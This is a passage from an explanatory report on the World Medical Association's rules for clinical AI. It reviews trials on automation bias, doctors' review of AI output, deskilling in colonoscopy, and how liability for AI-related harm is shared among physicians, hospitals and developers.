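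The joint statement is a compromise and doesn't amend the WMA's own rule. Nurses and pharmacists were unlikely to agree to give physicians the final decision on everything. But the compromise may be the better rule, because it would let pharmacists act on drug warnings and nurses on sepsis alerts, within the limits of their licences, without leaving the decision to "any user".

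## Does a doctor's review make AI-assisted care safer?

Doctors who use AI usually make fewer mistakes than doctors who don't. But they often follow the AI when it is wrong, and in several experiments AI alone did at least as well as doctors and AI together. Two large studies with real patients, in Sweden and Kenya, are more encouraging, though neither set-up followed the WMA's rule exactly.

The physician-in-the-loop rule assumes that physicians will correct AI errors often enough to justify the time they spend on review. It also assumes that they will not overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose an AI is right about 900 patients out of 1,000. A doctor who corrects half of its 100 mistakes fixes 50, but if the same doctor overrules 6% of the right answers, that adds 54 new mistakes. The review would then leave four more patients with wrong answers than the AI alone.

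More generally, let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the doctor wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which they aren't. A radiologist who finds one early cancer but also calls ten healthy women back for another scan has probably done well. Still, an experiment that measures only how often doctors catch mistakes doesn't show how often they introduce new ones.

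### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is hard to study on a ward because nobody knows at the time which AI outputs are wrong, so researchers plant the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

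The physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the gap on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared doctors' accuracy with and without misleading advice, at different levels of experience. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested category for each on the standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers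 fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Both experiments contain far more errors than a good AI system would make, because researchers would learn almost nothing from a doctor who met one error a month. The results are therefore not estimates of harm in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists who examine lung tissue. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings (0.2% of the total) a pathologist did harm by adopting its error.

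If people are worse at catching errors when they are rare, doctors may be less alert at work than in an experiment where a third of the advice is wrong.

Evidence from ordinary appointments is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some specialists received help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received that help, and did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that the doctors hadn't simply copied the AI's assessments. It might also mean the doctors paid little attention to the chatbot. The similarity between the notes also doesn't show whether anyone caught the chatbot's mistakes.

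### Doctors alone, AI alone, and both together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) started much of this research but is now mainly of historical interest. The study randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

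Later trials did find that doctors performed better with AI. In one on treatment decisions, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did no better than GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of working, with AI giving either the first opinion or the second. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with both than with conventional resources, but the trial didn't show that doctor and AI together were better than AI alone.

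A more recent study shows where the doctors' contribution goes wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

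The study's counts also reveal how CORA did by itself. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 608:

| | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) | CORA was right (644 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer was right | 31 | 577 |
| Physician's final answer was wrong | 61 | 67 |

The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors but got 67 questions wrong that CORA had answered correctly. In the formula, *c* was 34% and *w* was 10%, which is too high for review to reduce total errors when the AI is wrong one time in eight. The physicians scored about 12 percentage points higher with CORA than without it, but about five points lower than CORA alone.

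A dermatologist should clearly want to use CORA on questions like these, but it is less clear whether CORA does better with a dermatologist's help. Exam questions are a poor test of this because the text contains all the relevant information and exactly one answer is right. In a clinic, the doctor can feel the lump and ask the patient how long it has been there. On the other hand, the physicians used a version of CORA built on Llama-4 Scout. When the researchers ran CORA on GPT-5, itself no longer a new model, it answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. With a stronger AI, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

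Chanda and colleagues also looked at CORA's citations, which are meant to help a doctor check an answer. When a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. Physicians had good reason to trust an answer more when a citation supported it, because CORA was right on 93% of those questions and 66% of the others, but this misled them when CORA was wrong.

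The WMA expects explanations of AI outputs to enable "responsible use", but an explanation helps a reviewer only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. People also defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

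Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at telling diseased from healthy images. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling its doctors to be more sceptical could easily make this problem worse.

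### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial with real patients is MASAI, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the traditional method. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

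At least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram, but many mammograms no longer got a second reading. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

To find out whether this was safe, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These include the cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. Counting cancers found at screening would be less informative, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

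The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that AI improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women who were correctly given the all-clear was 98.5% in both groups.

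MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for many women. It doesn't show what the remaining radiologist adds, because no group had AI alone. The set-up also fits the WMA's rule imperfectly, because the risk score decided how many people would read a woman's mammogram before any physician had looked at it. If a physician had to review every score first, much of the saved time would be lost. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, suggested in AJMC that radiologists could use the saved time for other clinical work, which might shorten patients' waits.

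### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians decide on a diagnosis and treatment and an AI tool called AI Consult checks for mistakes, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the visit, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They aren't physicians, so the WMA's rule would require someone else to review the alerts.

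*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found that the clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and helped write it.

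These figures exclude the first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In that month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as those without it, whose alerts were logged but not shown to them. Penda made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers in handling alerts. By the end, 20% of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the other group.

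The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell over time in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool was teaching clinicians to avoid mistakes. Some clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that satisfied the software, though that could also be useful if the notes were better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether patients did better with AI Consult. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic, and after the researchers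 adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit, though it does make a large one unlikely. Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher and found no serious harm caused by the AI.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded. They judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those were responses to good advice, since only 82 alerts weren't judged safe and appropriate.

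The physicians in Pakistan relied too heavily on bad advice, while the officers in Nairobi seem to have put too little trust in good advice. Timing may be one reason for the difference. The Pakistani physicians could read the AI's suggestion while they were still working on the case, but an officer in Nairobi got an alert after writing down a decision and perhaps telling the patient about it. During development, Penda had noticed that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on what they had just told a patient. The trial also added no incentives for using the tool.

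This kind of checking takes little extra time or money. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four US cents per patient. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the results may not apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

### Do doctors lose the skills they need for review?

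A doctor who can't find a growth in the bowel unaided is unlikely to notice when AI misses one. If regular use of AI erodes doctors' skills, they would get worse at reviewing its work the longer they used it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors at four Polish centres became worse at colonoscopy without AI after they began using it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found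 at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and guessed that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. That may be right, but the study can't establish it. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were also a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect, but the researchers could only adjust for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*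 (2025).

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. The doctors may therefore have missed mostly less dangerous growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas in the study to be sure.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

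| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Individually, six doctors did worse, five did better and two did about the same.

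Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single Japanese centre either, but doctors tend to improve with that much practice, which could hide a loss.

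Even if the Polish result is right, it isn't enough reason for hospitals to avoid AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital gains 8.1 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, its overall detection rate rises as long as it uses AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. Patients would still be worse off when a doctor who is used to AI examines them without it. The 43% figure is rough, because the two rates come from different studies and not every extra growth matters. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors with AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may do nothing to prevent cancer.

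### Do the WMA's remedies work?

Under "Maintenance of competencies", the World Medical Association's statement requires physicians to keep their core clinical expertise. Handing tasks to AI must not erode their ability to provide safe care when AI is unavailable or unreliable. Healthcare organisations should support this with continuing education, refreshers in simulation, periodic skills maintenance and documented failover procedures, which are plans for working without the AI. If a hospital's X-ray software fails overnight, for example, staff need to know who will read the images and which to read first. Under "AI literacy requirements", training in AI must be part of every medical degree and of mandatory professional development afterwards.

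There is little direct evidence for any of this. The Pakistani trial is discouraging about AI training, since flawed advice misled its physicians even though they had all spent 20 hours learning about AI. But the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI after such training, but using good advice well is a different skill from spotting bad advice.

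Medical schools are only starting to test their teaching about AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot. It notes that there is little research on automation bias at that stage of training.

Core medical skill seems to offer better protection against wrong AI suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, in which the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more radiological training. The sample was small, and the trainees read descriptions of images, not the images themselves. But the result agrees with the mammogram experiment, where the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. This gives more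 support to the WMA's demand that doctors keep their clinical expertise than to its demand for courses on AI.

Penda's coaching is the most convincing example of training that changed what clinicians did with AI. It used alerts from their own clinics and gave them feedback on their own decisions, which a yearly online course wouldn't do. A hospital that copied it would need its doctors' agreement under the WMA's rules on clinicians' data. The coaching also taught clinicians to follow the AI more often, which would be dangerous with a tool that gave bad advice.

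The Polish centres already had doctors work without AI on some days, and the doctors' unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, occasional days without it aren't enough to maintain skills. Longer breaks might work better, and the Norwegian results don't rule that out, but neither study tested longer breaks, simulation refreshers or failover procedures. Failover procedures arguably need less proof, because any hospital that depends on software should have a plan for when it stops working, whether or not doctors are losing their skills.

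Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers also try cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept an answer. In one simple version, doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The physicians who used CORA did this, but in 17 of 48 decisions they still gave up a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one.

### When is review worth the time?

The formula gives a way to judge when review is likely to help. The table shows the largest share of an AI's right answers that a doctor can wrongly overrule before review causes more errors than it prevents:

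| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Doctor corrects 30% of errors | Doctor corrects 60% | Doctor corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.9% | 25.7% | 38.6% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

Almost any competent doctor improves the results of an AI that is wrong 30% of the time. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, even a doctor who catches nine in ten of its errors must leave more than 98% of its right answers alone to improve the results. This is possible if the doctor overrules the AI only for a definite reason, such as an allergy that isn't in the record, but overruling it on a hunch will probably do harm.

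However, an average error rate doesn't show whether an AI system is reliable on some cases and poor on others. Rajpurkar found that radiologists benefited most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain AI advice made them perform worse. He proposes letting AI read the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Doctors could then spend their time where it does the most good, but nobody would be there to catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it read confidently. Under the WMA's rule, a physician would have to review those cases too.

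The way a doctor reviews the AI's output also matters. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed finished work to the other. A doctor who sees the patient and the AI's suggestion together is therefore likely to add more than one who signs a stack of finished reports at the end of the day, but the WMA's rule allows both.

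Hospitals could find out which kind of review they have. The record of AI recommendations and final decisions that the WMA asks for doesn't show whether doctors were right to overrule the AI. If a hospital also had experts examine a sample of cases, including some where the doctor and the AI agreed, it could estimate all three numbers in the formula for its own doctors and software.

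## Who is responsible when AI contributes to harm?

In its 2025 statement, the WMA gives physicians final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but also calls for legal liability to be shared among everyone who contributed to the harm. These demands are compatible in principle, but a hospital can give its doctors final responsibility immediately, while sharing liability requires action by legislators or courts. Until they act, doctors may carry more of the blame than the WMA intends.

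### Accountability and liability

Under "Accountability", the World Medical Association writes that final responsibility for diagnosis, indication (the reason for a treatment) and therapy "must always lie with the physician". Under "Liability", it wants clear legal rules that cover developers, physicians and healthcare organisations. Each party's share of liability should reflect its role in design, deployment and use, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone".

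Professional accountability means that a doctor has to explain a decision to the patient, to colleagues and sometimes to the licensing body. Legal liability is mostly about who pays the patient compensation. A doctor can be accountable without being liable. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, nobody is hurt or owes compensation, but the licensing body may still ask for an explanation. A company may owe compensation for a defective pacemaker even if all its engineers were careful.

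This distinction removes most of the conflict between the two provisions. A doctor could answer for the decision to give a drug while the developer paid most of the damages. "Final" responsibility also doesn't have to mean sole responsibility, since the doctor makes only the last of many decisions that affect the patient.

Accountability and liability are harder to separate in court. A malpractice court asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, so lawyers for the patient or the developer could quote the physician-in-the-loop rule against a doctor who hadn't reviewed an AI output. The WMA also blurs the distinction by stating in its "Liability" provision that "accountability" should be shared.

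*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The WMA wants doctors to make those decisions to keep patients safe, but a developer could cite the same arrangement in its defence after almost any error. Other courts may rule differently. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

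### From the 2019 rule to shared liability

In 2019, the World Medical Association argued that developers and "those who mandate use" must be liable for harm from an AI system's malfunctions or inaccurate output, because developers usually know the most about the system's risks and are best placed to reduce them. The idea is that a company that has to pay for harm will try harder to prevent it. The passage doesn't mention liability for doctors.

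The 2019 rule is a problem because every diagnostic tool is sometimes inaccurate. Suppose radiologists miss eight cancers in every 1,000 patients without AI and five with it. Read literally, the rule could make the developer pay for the five missed cancers, even though its software prevented three other misses. That might keep a useful product off the market. The rule also doesn't address a doctor who approves an obviously wrong recommendation. The 2025 provision covers that doctor, but it gives courts no method for dividing responsibility.

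The 2025 provision on liability no longer mentions those who mandate the use of AI. Instead, the WMA recommends that healthcare facilities adopt AI when it demonstrably helps patients, "without mandating AI use as a condition for licensure, participation, or reimbursement". So a radiologist who works without AI should still be able to get a licence, and an insurer shouldn't refuse to pay for a scan because no AI has read it. The WMA doesn't define "participation", but it probably means membership of an insurer's network or a public health programme.

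It is odd that this recommendation is addressed to healthcare facilities, since they rarely issue licences or decide what insurers pay for. It also doesn't clearly cover a hospital telling its doctors to use its software, which is the pressure they are most likely to feel.

The best argument for the recommendation is that doctors shouldn't have final responsibility for the results of a tool they can't refuse. But compulsion is often useful in medicine. Hospitals require surgical teams to count their instruments before closing a wound, and few people would want to leave that to each surgeon. If an AI system prevented a death every month, an insurer might reasonably insist on it, yet the WMA's wording would rule that out however good the evidence was.

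The 2019 approach deals with this better because it allows the mandate but makes whoever imposes it liable for the tool's errors. The AMA still takes that view. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* reports that one of the AMA's early AI policies called for "clearly aligned liability and incentives" where AI use is mandatory. Under the policy the AMA adopted in November 2026, hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible if required use of an AI product leads to harmful errors.

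### One wrong dose

Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends drug doses, and a 78-year-old woman needs a blood thinner. Her kidneys, which clear the drug from her body, began to fail over the weekend. The software uses last month's kidney result and recommends the full dose. Her doctor has 25 more patients to see and approves the dose within seconds. She bleeds into her brain and survives with permanent damage. Five weeks earlier, a pharmacist had warned the hospital that the software sometimes used old kidney results, but nobody acted on the warning or told the developer.

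| | 2025 statement | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Has final responsibility for the dose, and a share of the liability | Liable for malpractice if a careful doctor would have checked the kidney result | Not liable under product law; national malpractice law applies |
| Hospital | Should have monitored the software; has a share of the liability | Usually liable for its employees' negligence, and in many states for its own | Liable under national law, and under product law if it built the software |
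| Developer | Has a share of the liability for the design | Possibly liable, but the doctor's final say may help its defence | Liable if a defect caused the harm, even if it was careful |

In the United States, the patient would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the bleed. Being busy is a poor defence, because careful doctors check kidney function before they give a drug like this. The doctor would have a better defence if the screen had shown "kidney function normal" without a date. The pharmacist's warning would be the most damaging evidence against the hospital, because it proves the hospital could have known. The claim against the developer is the least certain, partly because American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

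The European Union has settled that question in its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which expressly covers software, including AI. The patient must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. It is foreseeable that a hurried doctor won't check every dose, so the developer couldn't safely rely on an instruction to do so.

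A wrong dose doesn't by itself prove that the AI was defective. AI that used the right data but got a difficult case wrong might still be as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Software that uses last month's blood result when a newer one is available is easier to call defective. If the patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect that the patient has shown to be likely.

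The hospital's failure to pass on the warning wouldn't reduce what the developer owes her, although the developer might recover some of the money from the hospital. The directive also stops a developer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so a licensing agreement like the one in Alabama would offer much less protection.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and patients will bring claims under that law. Software already on the market stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless a substantial modification makes it a new product in law. Hospitals may therefore use AI covered by the old rules for years.

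Each country still sets its own rules on negligence by doctors and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

The WMA wants liability to be "proportional", which could leave an injured patient without full compensation. Suppose a court sets her damages at €1 million and finds the hospital 50% responsible, the developer 30% and the doctor 20%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, she gets €700,000. Under joint liability, she could collect the full €1 million from the hospital, which would then have to try to recover the developer's share. The WMA doesn't say which system it wants. The EU directive imposes joint liability on companies that are liable under it for the same damage.

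### The American Medical Association's framework

According to Muoio (2026) in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026. Like the WMA, the AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control.

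Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. In the dosing case, the hospital might convince a court that the developer was 30% responsible and then have to pay that 30% itself. The WMA's statement doesn't mention these clauses, though they could undo the proportional liability it asks for.

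Two weeks later, the AMA went further than the WMA by calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Patients would seek compensation from the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly from a health system that required the product's use, rather than through a malpractice claim against the physician. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Compulsory insurance would help patients injured by a product whose developer has gone bankrupt.

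In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles the dosing case, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check what went into it. A doctor in that position deserves some protection. But it isn't clear that the hurried doctor used the software "as intended", and the developer has a lot of influence over what that means. If the developer instructs doctors in the manual to verify every dose independently, almost any doctor who approves a wrong dose has failed to use the software as intended and would lose the protection.

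In *AMA issues new principles for AI development, deployment & use*, the American Medical Association (AMA) promised to push for limits on physicians' liability. This is unsurprising, since it represents physicians, whom patients can sue. The AMA later wrote in its comments on the White House's AI action plan that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform.

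The AMA could still be right. Jesse Ehrenfeld, who later co-hosted the WMA's webinars on AI, told TechNation that it "seems misguided" to place all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user, and the WMA agrees. But a law that protected doctors before patients had a workable claim against developers would leave some patients with nobody to sue. In a state that followed the Alabama decision, the doctor's protection and the developer's contract could together defeat the patient's claim.

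### Does the reviewer take the blame?

A well-known objection to human review is that the reviewer gets blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In medicine, the doctor would take the blame and so protect the developer and the hospital. The doctor in the dosing case partly fits this description, since the software and the workload both came from other people.

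Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as mock jurors. They judged radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest on a scan. Some participants read a version of the case without AI, while others read one of four versions in which the radiologist had used it.

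AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for the brain bleed:

| What the AI did | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The objection is strongest when both the AI and the radiologist miss the bleed. Jurors were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So the AI's failure didn't clearly excuse the radiologist, but it didn't add to the blame. Jurors decided only whether the radiologist had met the standard of care. They couldn't assign part of the blame to the developer or the hospital, so the study doesn't show how they would have divided it.

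Jurors were much harsher when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed its warning. But they judged the radiologist already knowing that the warning was right. If nine in ten of the AI's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist has to dismiss most of them to do the job well. According to Penn State, jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

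*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This could make automation bias worse, because a doctor who rejects a correct warning risks a lawsuit, while one who accepts a false alarm usually just orders another test. The WMA wants doctors to feel free to override AI, but fear of losing in court may push them to agree with it.

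A radiologist can still be legally safer with AI than without it. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten bleeds over a career, and every patient sues. At the study's rates, patients would win 5.6 of the ten cases on average. Now suppose AI flags eight of those bleeds and the radiologist accepts six of the warnings. Four misses remain, two with a warning and two without, and patients would win about 2.5 of those cases (2 × 0.729 + 2 × 0.5). The radiologist is more likely to lose a case after dismissing a warning, but has far fewer misses to be sued over.

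The radiologist's workflow also affects how much blame they receive. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a patient whose brain bleed the AI had flagged but the radiologist had missed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleed worse and caused irreversible damage (AJMC, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing what the AI had found. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

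Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, the study's corresponding author, told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. Yet the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. A hospital could adopt double reading because it looks careful in court, without knowing whether it prevents mistakes.

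These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. The participants read a short description, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before deciding. Many malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. In much of Europe, judges decide such cases without a jury.

The main reply to the objection is that someone at the bedside has to be responsible, and the doctor is often the only one who can notice that the patient doesn't match the data. In the dosing case, the developer had never met the patient, while the doctor could have looked up her latest kidney result in under a minute. If approving a dose carried no responsibility, doctors would have less reason to check. As well as holding doctors responsible, the WMA wants them to take part in decisions about which technology to use, to be able to override it, and to be free to report incidents.

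This is a good reply when the doctor has the time and information to find the error. It fails when the software hides the date of the blood result or the hospital allows only ten seconds for each decision. Doctors also can't test an AI system's general reliability by themselves. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises a proposal by W. Nicholson Price II and colleagues that physicians should encourage professional organisations to evaluate the algorithms used in their field. A doctor who relied on software that had passed such an evaluation would probably be easier to defend.

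A hospital that adopts the physician-in-the-loop rule can treat its doctors fairly without waiting for new laws. It could set a minimum time for reviewing high-risk recommendations, refuse to sign indemnification clauses, and promise to cover any damages against a doctor who followed its review procedure. The hospital would then have a financial reason to act on the pharmacist's warning.

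## What may patients know, refuse and challenge?

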